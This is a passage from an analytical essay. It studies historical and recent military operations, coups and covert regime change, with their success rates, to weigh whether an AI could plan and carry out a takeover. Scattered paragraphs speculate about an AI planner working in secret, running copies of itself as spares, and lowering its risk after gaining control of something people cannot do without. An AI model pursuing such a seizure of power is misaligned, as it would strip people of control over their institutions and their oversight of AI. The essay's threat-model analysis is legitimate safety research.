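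The move also weakened the fallback plan, because the Escambray Mountains were close to Trinidad but not to Zapata. After the defeat, officers explained in the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) that the Brigade had received no guerrilla training after it was organised. They had discussed the fallback only with battalion commanders and above, to avoid "defeatist talk", and the Brigade's three senior officers had refused to consider evacuation. Kennedy's staff nevertheless believed that a beaten force could disappear into the countryside.

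The air strikes were the first stage of the operation and the last to be scaled back. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Kennedy cancelled half of the advance strikes three days before the landing and cancelled the next round altogether the day before.

### A "fair chance"

On 3 February 1961, while Trinidad was still the site, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara an evaluation of the plan. They thought the early stages promising. With surprise, and if the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences, the air strikes should succeed, and so should a lightly opposed landing. But they also gave some serious warnings:

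- Plans and personnel for supply were "marginal at best" and would fail against moderate, determined resistance.
- The shipping left no margin for miscalculation or unforeseen events.
- Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had specifically logistic tasks.
- The rifle companies had not practised a landing from the sea, and nobody had scheduled any practice.
- Ships would load at several ports and sail separately, each without knowledge of the others' orders.
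- Without a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead.

The Chiefs admitted that their opinion of the Brigade's fighting quality came from "second and third hand reports" and asked for an independent inspection. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on political factors. They nonetheless concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and might contribute to Castro's eventual fall even if it did not succeed at once.

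Many people now believe that "fair" meant 30%. The figure comes from David Gray, who wrote the evaluation as a brigadier general and about 15 years later told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. Wyden published this in 1979. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), a study of how officials deal with uncertainty, repeats the figure and gives that source in a footnote. A report of one of Friedman's talks, published by Hamilton College, omits the source and presents it as fact that the Chiefs preferred not to write "three-out-of-ten".

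Gray's recollection is decent evidence of what he meant but much weaker evidence of what the Chiefs thought. He was speaking long after a disaster and was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. The evaluation contains no number, and its tone is more hopeful than 30% would suggest. McNamara gives him some support, having said within weeks of the defeat that he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. But General David Shoup, who as head of the Marine Corps sat with the Chiefs on Marine matters, told the same inquiry that "the plan they had should have accomplished the mission". The officers probably never agreed on a probability. Even if Gray was right, his figure applied to Trinidad and a fuller set of air strikes, not to the landing that took place.

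The vague word allowed people with opposite views to believe that they agreed. Supporters of the invasion quoted it in briefing papers, and Kennedy came to think that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. A simple model shows how much the meaning matters. Let success be worth *B* and failure cost *C*, both compared with doing nothing. A plan with probability of success *p* is worth attempting only if

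$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$

Approving the plan makes sense only if the benefit of success is at least 2.3 times the harm from failure when the chance of success is 30%, or 0.43 times when it is 70%. Anyone who puts the ratio between those two figures should approve the plan if "fair" means 70% and reject it if "fair" means 30%.

The word "fair" also made it harder to see which stage of the plan was weakest. Suppose the Chiefs had given the landing a 75% chance of initial success and the whole plan a 30% chance. Those figures would have implied that, after a successful landing, the uprising or follow-on forces had a 40% chance of success, and someone would have had to defend that estimate.

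Ken Pollack, a former CIA analyst, objected in an interview carried by WUSF (2014), a public radio station, that a figure such as 67% suggests more certainty than analysts have. In 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Their answers ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama complained that they gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes a 1976 experiment with percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose director had asked why his analysts could not do what weather forecasters did. The CIA's reviewer of *War and Chance* considers Friedman's preference for single figures over ranges too radical for all but the keenest supporters of numbers.

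Still, unlike Kennedy, Obama could see that his advisers disagreed. Friedman also reports, from experiments with national security professionals, that explicit probabilities make people more cautious about risking lives and resources. That caution would have been useful in 1961, although Kennedy could not have learned from a number whether Cubans would rise up.

### How the ammunition ran out

President Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to investigate with Robert Kennedy, the attorney general; Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy; and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Burke and Dulles were investigating institutions they led, and Robert Kennedy was investigating his brother's government. The group's factual account is detailed, and nobody has seriously challenged its main point, that the Brigade lost because it ran out of ammunition.

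The Cuba Study Group inquiry (1961) traced the ammunition shortage to several causes. The men, most of them in their first battle, fired too much. At about 9:30 on the first morning, Castro's aircraft sank two freighters, one of which carried a ten-day reserve of ammunition. The other should already have landed most of its supplies, but the ships' boats had trouble with their outboard motors and the battalion responsible for unloading was slow. The remaining ships fled out to sea. Two other freighters ignored orders to gather 50 miles offshore, and the US Navy caught up with them 110 and 218 miles south of Cuba.

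One of the supply ships returned on the second evening, but by the time its ammunition had been moved to smaller craft, too little of the night remained to unload it on the beach. The convoy commander asked for American destroyers and jets, and warned that his Cuban crew would mutiny if he sent them back without them. CIA headquarters called off the convoy without asking Kennedy for air cover.

The bad motors, frightened crews and wasted ammunition were friction in Clausewitz's sense, but a more careful plan would have removed much of it. The Chiefs had warned about the lack of margin in shipping ten weeks before the landing. The planners had also put a large share of the reserve ammunition on a single ship, where one attack could destroy it. The CIA officer in charge of the ships had no way to control the freighters or even find them, and there was no command ship offshore.

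According to Newsweek, a CIA officer named Lynch fired on his own side's aircraft because he could not tell them from Castro's. The planners had chosen the B-26 bomber partly because Castro's air force flew it too, so that the raids could pass for the work of Cuban defectors, and this disguise made such confusion more likely.

### The price of deniability

Deniability meant that the United States could plausibly claim to have had no part in the operation. Surprise was a separate aim, which the Brigade needed and by most accounts achieved. Castro knew that an invasion was coming, but not where or when. Cuban intelligence had reported on the exiles' training base in Guatemala four months before the landing (National Security Archive, 2026).

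The Cuba Study Group listed the ways that keeping the American role deniable limited air operations. The exiles could use only old B-26s, because jets would have suggested American involvement. The planes had to fly from Nicaragua, so each bomber needed about nine hours between attacks. The rules barred napalm and kept American contract pilots from flying missions over the beach. The same policy kept Americans off the freighters, where they might have stopped the crews from fleeing.

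Cancelling the dawn strike was the most damaging restriction. Kennedy's advisers worried about the strike's effect on a United Nations debate, in which the American ambassador had just blamed the first raid on defectors, as he believed. The Study Group also found that nobody had made the strike plan entirely clear to Kennedy or the secretary of state beforehand. CIA officials then had a chance to explain to Kennedy what cancellation would probably do to the landing, but did not take it.

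By then the operation was no longer secret. Kirkpatrick quotes a Cuban defector who complained of "entirely too many Americans running around the area waving money" in Miami in 1960, and Kirkpatrick himself called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". According to the National Security Archive (2000), Taylor's group concluded that officials should have recognised by November 1960 that the operation could not remain covert under the CIA. Dulles told the group that he should have said so to Eisenhower at the time. The planners kept accepting serious military handicaps to preserve a deniability that had largely disappeared, and an able planner with no stake in the project would probably have noticed.

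The same planner might have examined Castro's jets more closely. The Chiefs listed no jets among Cuba's aircraft in their evaluation, but they warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba turned out to have jets, pilots and missiles. Cuba did have a few T-33 jet trainers, and the Study Group found that planners had not fully appreciated their importance. Dulles professed surprise at how effective they were, but Pfeiffer, the CIA historian who later wrote the agency's long account of the operation, says that the project's air staff and the Brigade's pilots knew the jets carried machine guns. As with the dust table in the Eagle Claw files, people on the planners' own side already had the important information.

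### Four explanations

The Study Group traced the failure to an ammunition shortage caused by Castro's surviving aircraft and, at a deeper level, to a government that ran a small war through ad hoc meetings, without written plans or a single official in charge below the president. Taylor also judged that the Brigade was too small to hold its beachhead even with proper air support. Warner estimates that about 1,500 men faced as many as 13,500 regular troops within 12 hours, as well as several thousand militia. Dulles and Burke disagreed with Taylor, so the four members were evenly split on whether the plan could have worked.

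Kirkpatrick blamed the CIA. He interviewed about 125 of its employees and left the purely military phase and the decisions of officials outside the agency to others. His main charge was that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that large numbers of Cubans would or could join the invaders. The analysts responsible for judging this worked for the section planning the invasion, and outsiders, who did not know the plan, could not check their work. He thought CIA officials should at some point have told Kennedy to stop. When others blamed the cancelled strike for the failure, he asked why one hasty decision could ruin the project. Colleagues suspected him of wanting Bissell's job, and Warner finds his report rambling, but his question about the strike is still a good one.

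Bissell answered in January 1962 with *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, written by his assistant Tracy Barnes, who had worked on the project for a year. Barnes argued that losing control of the air doomed the landing, that each reason for losing it went back to a policy decision in Washington, and that perfect organisation would not have helped. Without air cover the Brigade lost its reconnaissance, its substitute for artillery, its attacks on enemy supply lines and its own resupply, so nobody tested whether Cubans would have risen up under better conditions.

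Barnes was right about the sequence of events. Castro's surviving aircraft were a single cause of several failures, like the dust in Iran, and they also blocked the escape by sea. But he conceded that even the cancelled strike would not have been certain to destroy Castro's air force, that 17 air crews might not have been enough, and that the CIA may have underestimated the militia's morale. He also wrote that the reason for relying on an invasion was that the resistance had seemed to be getting weaker, so by his own account the evidence for an uprising was poor.

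Pfeiffer defended the CIA more fiercely. He argued that political restrictions had guaranteed failure before the launch, and he suspected Taylor's group of slanting the record to protect the president. One member of the group had suggested that Kennedy did not know how bad the ammunition shortage was, but Robert Kennedy wrote shortly afterwards that his brother had realised on the first day that there would be trouble. Pfeiffer worked for the CIA, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's historians thought his attack on Kirkpatrick's survey unfit to publish because of its poor scholarship and "polemical tone".

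The admissions Pfeiffer collected from colleagues are probably the most valuable part of his work, since they went against the CIA's interest. When asked why he had not cancelled a project whose forces were too weak, Bissell said the planners were "psychologically and every other way committed". Another officer, Dick Drain, said they had "let the op run us rather than the other way around". The White House felt some of this pressure too. The Study Group noted in *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961), a draft record probably by Taylor, that the government had to use the Brigade quickly or disband it.

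The long quarrel over the cancelled strike may matter less than it seems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plan had a 70% chance of controlling the air, then a 50% chance of holding the beachhead, then a 20% chance of setting off an uprising or a mutiny. The whole plan would succeed 7% of the time. Making control of the air certain would raise that only to 10%, because an uprising or a mutiny would still be unlikely.

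### What a better planner could have caught

Warner thinks the plan's main gap was in how it would get from a beachhead to Castro's fall. In Guatemala in 1954, a small CIA-backed exile force had brought down President Jacobo Arbenz even though it was not winning on the battlefield. American officials had met repeatedly with wavering Guatemalan colonels and urged them to remove him, and the colonels eventually did. The Cuban plan included no similar effort. Castro had replaced the old army with loyal followers, and the CIA had no access to senior officers. Yet by March 1961 the planners were predicting that his forces would "largely disintegrate" when they met trained opponents, a prediction Warner calls "wishful thinking disguised as analysis".

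He also accepts the historian Piero Gleijeses's suggestion that the White House and the CIA had different plans in mind if the Brigade began to lose. Kennedy's people thought that it would escape and become guerrillas. CIA leaders claimed to agree, but assumed that Kennedy would send American troops to save it. Bissell probably also expected an assassin to kill Castro before the landing. The agency had given poison pills to a Cuban official, who then got "cold feet". A frank conversation between Kennedy and Dulles would have exposed the misunderstanding about rescue.

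The main causes divide roughly as follows:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What better planning could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Bad motors, slow unloading, wasted ammunition | Friction | Reduce it with practice and more supply troops |
| Freighters out of control | Friction, made worse by deniability | Prevent most of it |
| Old aircraft, distant bases | Political limit known in advance | Show that the plan could not work within it |
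| Dawn strike cancelled on the eve | Political friction | Perhaps prevent it, had Kennedy understood the plan |
| Castro's jets underrated | Error | Correct it from facts already known |
| Expected uprising or army collapse | False assumption | Expose it |
| Expected rescue or escape to the hills | Wishful planning | Expose it |

Friction therefore explains why the Brigade lost so quickly, but probably not why the operation eventually failed. The plan depended on an uprising, and there was little evidence that one would happen, even long before any motor broke. Barnes was right that nobody tested this assumption, so this judgement cannot be certain. But two people inside the project had reached a similar view. J. C. King, the head of the CIA's Western Hemisphere division, said at the first planning meeting that only force would remove the government unless Castro, his brother Raúl and Che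 Guevara died together, which he thought highly unlikely. Colonel Hawkins, the Marine who planned the landing, blamed the cancelled strike for the defeat, but he also concluded in May 1961 that only the open use of American force could overthrow Castro.

Frankness would have mattered at least as much as cognitive ability. Hawkins had recommended dropping the operation if policy ruled out adequate air support. The doubts were on paper, but the people who reported to Kennedy wanted the project to continue. A cleverer planner who was equally attached to the project might only have written more persuasive briefings. This resembles Elkus's account of Putin's advisers before the invasion of Ukraine, though the Bay of Pigs planners misled themselves as well.

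Both failures were largely reducible, but in different senses. In Iran, better planning would probably have got the rescuers past Desert One, and a better planner might have succeeded with much the same plan. The Cuban plan offered no such chance with American troops ruled out, and the best advice available was to call off the landing.

A superhuman AI planner might avoid disasters like the Bay of Pigs by recognising hopeless plans and rejecting them. Its success rate would then be higher than that of human planners, even if it were no better at carrying out intricate plans.

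## Complicated operations that succeeded

Eagle Claw and the Bay of Pigs are unusually well documented because they failed. In both cases the government appointed investigators, and their reports eventually became public. Successful operations seldom get that scrutiny, and some never come to light. Anyone who looks for examples of intricate plans will therefore find a disproportionate share of failures.

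This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the distortion. Suppose that 60 of 100 secret operations succeed, and that the public eventually hears of 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes. The public then knows of 36 failures and 18 successes, so operations seem to fail 67% of the time, although the true rate is 40%.

Leaders do announce some successes. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump and the Special Operations Panacea* (2026), Donald Trump held a press conference after the 2019 raid in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, just as Barack Obama had publicised the bin Laden raid. Leaders probably keep a success secret when it would lose its value if revealed.

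Leaving out cancelled plans distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If the planners in the example had also drawn up and cancelled 50 hopeless operations, 90 of their 150 plans, or 60%, would have been bound to fail. The institute gives the example of a raid in Yemen that officials prepared under Obama, who never approved it. Trump approved it over dinner within weeks of taking office in 2017. An American died in the raid, which missed its reported target, an al-Qaeda leader. The raid on al-Baghdadi followed a much more deliberate review. Two raids prove little, but they fit the idea that careful review prevents some failures.

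An able AI planner would reject hopeless plans, as human planners do, so its record should be compared with the success rate of operations that people attempted. However, it might find no plan worth attempting.

Attempted raids are also unusually hard. Schroden (2020) argues in *Why Special Operations* that leaders choose them when both ordinary methods and doing nothing look too risky. Raids are therefore a poor guide to routine military work, but a better guide to seizing power, which is also hard.

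### Two collections of cases

Vandenbroucke's *Perilous Options* studies four American operations: the Bay of Pigs, the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, the 1975 attempt to free the crew of the merchant ship Mayaguez from Cambodian forces, and Eagle Claw. All four went badly in some respect. At Son Tay and in the Mayaguez operation, the people the attackers had come to rescue were somewhere else.

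William McRaven's *Spec Ops* examines eight operations, nearly all successful. McRaven, a US Navy SEAL officer, wrote the first version as a master's thesis in 1993 and later commanded the raid that killed bin Laden. Six of his cases come from the Second World War, including the German capture of the Belgian fort Eben Emael and the rescue of Benito Mussolini from a mountaintop hotel. The other two are the Son Tay raid and the Israeli rescue of hijacking hostages at Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976.

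Both books include the Son Tay raid. The raiders spent 26 minutes at the camp and left in good order, but the North Vietnamese had already moved the prisoners. McRaven calls it "the best modern example of a successful spec op", and its execution probably deserves the praise, although it freed nobody. People who agree on the facts can therefore calculate different success rates, depending on whether they define success as executing the plan well or achieving its purpose. The purpose matters more for the AI argument, since a takeover that ran smoothly but didn't gain power would have failed.

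McRaven drew his lessons from a select number of successful missions, according to *Spec Ops*, a Sandboxx article about his thesis. This limits what he can show. Even if every successful raid had a fast assault, he couldn't tell whether speed was the reason without a comparable set of failed raids, which might have been just as fast. His cases also had what he calls "virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence", which few plotters have.

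### Relative superiority

McRaven wanted to explain why small forces sometimes beat large ones, as at Eben Emael in 1940, where 69 German commandos defeated 650 Belgians inside a very strong fortress. Such victories seem to go against Clausewitz, who held that defence is the stronger form of war and that numbers matter most in an attack.

His answer is relative superiority, a decisive advantage that a smaller attacking force gains over a larger or well-defended enemy at a particular moment. At Eben Emael the Germans gained it within five minutes by using gliders and explosive charges that the defenders did not expect. The Belgians fought on for another day, but the outcome was hardly in doubt. Attackers must keep this advantage until the mission is over, since losing it can be catastrophic.

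He draws this as a graph of the chance of success against time. The chance rises slowly as the force approaches, then jumps when it gains relative superiority. The region above the curve up to that jump is the area of vulnerability, and the longer the approach takes, the more chances there are for friction to ruin the mission. In the Mussolini rescue, the vulnerable period was 12% of the mission, according to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025).

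Six principles are meant to shrink the area of vulnerability:

- Simplicity: the plan has few parts that can go wrong.
- Security: the enemy does not learn of it.
- Repetition: the force rehearses it realistically, many times.
- Surprise: the enemy is unprepared at the moment of attack.
- Speed: the force reaches its objective before the defenders can react.
- Purpose: everyone understands the aim and is committed to it.

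Eagle Claw broke at least two of these, since its plan had nine stages and the whole force never rehearsed the final version together. That fits the theory, though it is easy to find broken principles after a failure. Security and repetition also conflict, as the Eagle Claw planners discovered. Successful raids do not always follow the list either. The Objective Standard's *William McRaven* reports that he considers simplicity the hardest principle to get right, and the British raid on Saint-Nazaire in 1942 was far from simple. It involved 611 men and so many targets that the attackers lost heavily, but an old destroyer packed with explosives rammed the dry dock and put it out of use for the rest of the war. The Small Wars Journal reviewer, a Romanian special operations officer, adds that McRaven underrates luck and enemy mistakes.

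His account of an Italian attack on Alexandria harbour in 1941 shows how a small force can prevail despite friction. Lieutenant Luigi Durand de la Penne and a second diver rode a manned torpedo, a small underwater craft, past nets, patrol boats and depth charges to the British battleship Valiant. Under the ship, the craft became too heavy and sank into the mud, and the second diver lost consciousness and floated to the surface. Durand de la Penne, exhausted and freezing in a torn suit, spent 40 minutes moving the torpedo into position alone and completed the mission.

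McRaven credits courage and perseverance, two of what Clausewitz called the moral factors. Time also mattered, because the breakdown happened at a stage where one man could make up for it by hard labour, and nobody interrupted him for 40 minutes. With British divers in the water, the same breakdown would probably have ended the attack. He could not have guaranteed those 40 minutes by planning, but planners can schedule an operation's fragile stages where there is time for repairs.

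### The rescue of April 2026

Early on 3 April 2026, five weeks into the US-Israeli war with Iran, a shoulder-fired missile brought down an American F-15E fighter in the mountains south of Isfahan. Its pilot and weapons officer ejected and landed about five miles apart. Rescuing them took two operations.

The first rescue took place in daylight. About six hours after the crash, helicopters from a force of 21 aircraft picked up the pilot under heavy fire, according to The Aviationist's *New Details Emerge About Rescue Mission Deep Inside Iran* (2026), which draws on a White House briefing. The trailing helicopter took several hits, and its crew had minor injuries. Iranian fire also damaged an A-10 attack aircraft so badly that its pilot ejected over friendly territory on the way home.

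The weapons officer was harder to find. The missile had damaged his parachute, and specialists later estimated from his injuries that he hit the ground at 70 to 100 miles an hour. He told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that he climbed a 7,000-foot ridge with a broken back, arm and shoulder, according to Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026). American commanders counted about 1,500 Iranians within ten miles of the area.

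For about 14 hours the military did not know whether he was alive. Then it picked up an intermittent signal from his beacon, and officials had to make sure that no Iranian was using his equipment to set a trap. Those checks took hours more, according to Ynet's *After 14 hours and a broken signal*, which cites a New York Times account based on 12 current and former officials. The CIA used its own technology to locate and identify him. It also spread a rumour in Iran that Americans had already found him and were driving him out of the country. Meanwhile, officials kept the pilot's rescue secret to protect his colleague.

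The second operation began after dark on 4 April and used 155 aircraft, including 64 fighters, 48 refuelling tankers, four bombers and 13 rescue aircraft. Many served as decoys, according to Air University's *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran*, and American aircraft attacked seven places so that the Iranians would not know which one mattered. Two MC-130 transport planes landed nearly 100 troops on an improvised airstrip inside Iran. Small helicopters from the transports then flew to the ridge and brought the officer back.

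The plan then broke down because the transports could not take off. *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* (Stewart, Ali and Pamuk, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes an official who blamed a mechanical failure. The White House and the New York Times's sources said that the planes were stuck in the sand. *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops* (Slayton, 2026) gives the same explanation five months later, so sand is more likely. Commanders sent in three lighter aircraft. The troops waited for hours, and the last of them left after sunrise on 5 April. American forces then destroyed both transports and the helicopters left behind (four by Reuters's count), but no American died in the operation.

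Some details remain in dispute. PBS's *What to know about the rescue of a U.S. aviator shot down* reports Iran's claim that it shot down a transport and two helicopters, but pictures of wreckage from the landing site fit the American account better. Israel National News' *Shot down over Iran* (2026) says the commandos fought Iranian forces during the rescue. The Irish Times' *‘We got him’* (2026) says they fired heavily to keep Iranians away but never got into a firefight, and the New York Times account agrees.

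Nearly all of this account comes from American officials, who had a success to celebrate. Slayton called the September interview the first real update in nearly six months. No public inquiry has examined why heavy aircraft landed on ground where they got stuck, or how close the operation came to disaster. The Eagle Claw investigators, by contrast, counted the rotor blades the Navy had sent back for inspection. Published accounts therefore probably understate the friction in successful operations.

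### Why 2026 went better than 1980

| | Eagle Claw, 1980 | Second rescue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To be rescued | 53 hostages under guard, most of them in an embassy in the capital | One injured officer hiding on a mountain |
| Aircraft | 44 | 155 |
| Ground force | About 120 | Nearly 100 |
| Had to stay secret | The whole operation | The place and time |
| Reserve | Two spare helicopters, one too few | Three lighter aircraft, sent in when needed |
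| American deaths | 8 | None |

The later mission had a simpler goal. The rescuers did not have to storm a building, drive through Tehran, or free captives whom guards might kill. According to The Irish Times, American officials also said people in the area strongly opposed the regime.

Mass, or the quantity of force, made a large difference. By then the United States had flown about 13,000 missions and controlled most of the sky, so it could jam electronics and bomb the roads leading to the area. The Eagle Claw planners could not have used such force without alerting the hostages' guards. In 2026 the Iranians already knew that the Americans were looking for someone. Noise over seven places helped hide the right one, so the mission could be conspicuous and still surprise them.

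In 2026 the Americans needed only one fact, the officer's location. It was easy to confirm once found, and the officer carried a transmitter to help them find it. The 1980 planners, by contrast, had to prepare to search several buildings. The better information in 2026 did not extend to the airstrip, where the transports got stuck even though special operations forces had prepared it in advance for emergencies.

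Practice probably helped, though its effect is hard to measure. In a 2023 exercise in Wyoming, pictured in The Aviationist's report, crews landed the same type of transport on a highway and unloaded small helicopters from it for a simulated rescue. Almost no units of this kind existed in 1980.

The official who spoke to Reuters credited quick decision-making with saving the mission. Commanders did improvise, but this depended on having aircraft available and crews who could land on a rough strip. They also chose lighter planes; two more heavy transports might have sunk into the same sand, a common-cause failure like the dust of 1980.

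Spare capacity thus seems to have mattered most once the Americans had found the officer. The planners did not prevent the friction, but the mission succeeded despite it because they could abandon two aircraft worth more than $100 million each. They were also lucky that the officer survived a fall that could easily have killed him and that no Iranian force overran the stranded troops. Retired Colonel Cedric Leighton, quoted in Ynet's *Israel fed intel, blocked strikes*, listed dust and mountainous terrain among the things that could have wrecked the mission.

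The rescue therefore shows that intricate operations can survive serious breakdowns, which weakens one half of the AI sceptics' argument. But this one survived through resources that cleverness alone does not supply, which supports the other half. An AI working in secret would have trouble assembling reserves on that scale. If it could run many copies of itself, they might serve as easily made spares, although copies that reason alike may also make the same mistake.

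### Other recent successes

On 3 January 2026, American special operations troops seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela from his bedroom at night. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the raid "nearly flawlessly executed". That praise carries some weight because the essay criticises the policy behind the raid, but it appeared the same month, too soon for most mishaps to have become public. The raid followed four months of American strikes on Venezuelan boats, so Maduro's government knew that it was in danger, but not when the raid would come. The Americans depended on accurate reporting of where he would be that night. If he had moved at the last minute, they could have missed him, as the 1970 Son Tay raid missed the prisoners it was sent to rescue.

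President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones in its attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, which came a year, six months and nine days after planning began. Ukrainian agents brought the drones into Russia and launched them near the bases, so discovery at any time in those 18 months could have ended the operation. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it had probably hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten, which was still a serious loss for Russia. The attack shows that long preparation inside a hostile country can stay secret.

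The 2011 bin Laden raid had a more visible breakdown. One of the helicopters crash-landed in his compound, but the assault team carried on and left with the help of a reserve aircraft. As in Iran 15 years later, the loss was expensive but could have been disastrous without a spare.

### From a raid to lasting control

All of these operations had long preparation, a narrow goal and a short exposed phase. Commanders planned the rescue of the weapons officer in only two days, but the units, the airstrip and the procedures had existed for much longer.

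A short exposed phase matters because risk accumulates. Suppose that while an operation is exposed, disasters strike at a constant average rate of *h* per hour. Its chance of surviving *T* hours is then

$P = e^{-hT}$

At a hypothetical average rate of one disaster every ten hours, a 26-minute raid like Son Tay would avoid disaster 96% of the time, while a force exposed for two days would do so less than 1% of the time. For a force to have a 90% chance of lasting a year, the rate would have to be about 8,000 times lower.

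Taking power permanently is a long operation in this sense. McRaven wrote that "holding actions are not conducive to special operations", because the force would have to keep its relative superiority for too long. The Small Wars Journal reviewer contrasts the minutes at Son Tay with the years that special forces spent in Mosul and Raqqa, where the theory is of little use.

The American raid that seized Venezuela's ruler took one night, and within hours officials in Washington were giving conflicting reasons for it. Trump soon said that the United States would control Venezuela and its oil production, perhaps for years. Kiras (2006), in *Special Operations and Strategy*, argues that strikes on enemy leaders tempt governments because they seem to escape friction, imperfect knowledge and politics. But seizing a ruler can be easier than controlling his country, because everyone who obeyed him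 must then decide whether to obey someone else.

The constant rate in the formula is too pessimistic for a successful usurper. Someone who has won over the police and the army can arrest opponents and lower the risk month by month, much as relative superiority lowers it within a raid. Some usurpers keep power for decades. If an AI gained control of something people could not do without, its risk might decline in a similar way. But it would first have to get through a dangerous period much longer than 26 minutes, with opponents who knew what it was trying to do.

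## How often coups, assassinations, covert regime change and raids succeed

To find out how often a kind of operation succeeds, researchers list every attempt they can find, whatever the outcome, and count the successes. They can't calculate this rate from famous operations alone, because people remember those for how they ended. Political scientists have compiled lists of coups and of American efforts to overthrow foreign governments, and economists have done the same for attempts to kill national leaders. Commentators have published rougher tallies of hostage rescues.

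### The figures

O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 70 American attempts to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, including the Bay of Pigs landing, based mainly on declassified documents. The United States tried to hide its role in 64 of them, which included assassination plots, sponsored coups, secret interference in elections and aid to dissident groups. An American-backed government took power in 25 of these 64 (39%). The other six were open military interventions, and four of them succeeded (67%). In *Roundtable 13-3*, a discussion of the book, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) repeat her covert figure and dispute her theory much more than her counting.

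The usual source on coups is a dataset that Powell and Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. It succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The dataset lists 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024, of which 245, almost exactly half, succeeded. These totals will change soon, because when Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they announced that substantial revisions would follow within weeks.

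The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts a broader range of events from 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them.

*Hit or Miss?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2009) counts 298 publicly reported attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed the leader.

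The evidence on hostage rescues is weaker. A guest on PBS made what he called a quick count of recent attempts by American, British or French commandos in five countries, and found that 14 of 19 had freed at least some of the hostages. An opinion article in The Hill, *A grim choice*, gives a figure of 15 of 20 since 2001. The two counts probably share most of their cases, so they are not independent evidence. Special operators put the success rate at about 50%, according to the Star Tribune's *SEAL Team 6 and the high costs of trying to save American lives*. That article followed at least three failed American attempts in about five months of 2014, which may have made them more pessimistic.

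| What people attempted | Years | Attempts | What counts as success | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American covert regime change | 1947–89 | 64 | American-backed government takes power | 39% | 28–51% |
| American overt regime change | 1947–89 | 6 | American-backed government takes power | 67% | 30–90% |
| Coups, narrow definition | 1950–2024 | 491 | Plotters hold power for seven days | 50% | 45–54% |
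| Coups, wide definition | 1945–2026 | 880 | Coup goes through | 54% | 50–57% |
| Coups, wide definition, with known conspiracies | 1945–2026 | 1,161 | Coup goes through | 41% | 38–44% |
| Assassination of national leaders | 1875–2004 | 298 | Leader dies | 20% | 16–25% |
| Hostage rescues by Western forces | from 2001 | 20 | At least some hostages go free | 75% | 53–89% |

The last column shows how much chance alone could have moved each rate. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, with an observed rate $\hat{p} = s/n$, the ends of the interval are

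$\dfrac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the same kind of attempt had a fixed underlying chance of success, and each attempt were independent of the others, an interval calculated this way would contain that chance about 95 times in 100.

Six cases give an interval so wide that it rules out very little. The gap between overt and covert regime change looks large, but if the two methods were equally good, overt operations would still do at least this well by luck about one time in five. The coup figures are much more precise, but that doesn't make them the right figures for other kinds of plot. The choices made in compiling each list also matter more than the statistical noise.

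### What each list counts as success

The definition of success differs in nearly every row of the table. Seven days in power is a sensible test of whether a coup worked, but it also counts a junta that collapses on the eighth day as a success. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that builds on the Powell and Thyne data, reports that leaders who come to power through coups have shorter tenures. The dissertation also uses Archigos, a database of national leaders, which lists only about 145 irregular exits from office of any kind between 1945 and 2015, compared with 245 successful coups in the Powell and Thyne data. The difference in years covered is too small to explain this gap, so the two teams must be counting different things.

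O'Rourke counts an operation as a success if American-backed forces took power, but some of her successes involved no overthrow. One is Italy in 1947–68, where Washington secretly helped the Christian Democrats, who already led the government, keep winning elections. She also codes Afghanistan as a success ending in 1989, when Soviet troops left, although the communist government in Kabul survived until 1992. Other researchers could reasonably code several such cases differently, and recoding four of the 64 entries would change the success rate by about six percentage points.

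Her longer-term results, summarised by Rovner and colleagues, are worse than the 39% suggests. Governments that the United States had installed were no less likely than others to get into a militarised dispute with it (a confrontation involving the threat, display or use of force) over the next ten years. They were no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations, and trade with it did not grow faster. Where the attempt failed, the surviving government was considerably more likely to clash with the United States. Targeted countries also had a higher risk of civil war or mass killing afterwards. If success means achieving the operation's purpose, the rate must be well below 39%, although nobody has put a figure on it.

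Reputation is also a poor guide to how often covert operations succeed. Cormac (2021) argues that success in covert action is partly a social construct, and cites the "golden age of CIA operations" as an example. The agency owes that reputation largely to its coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The United States began and ended 19 covert attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1958, and only four succeeded.

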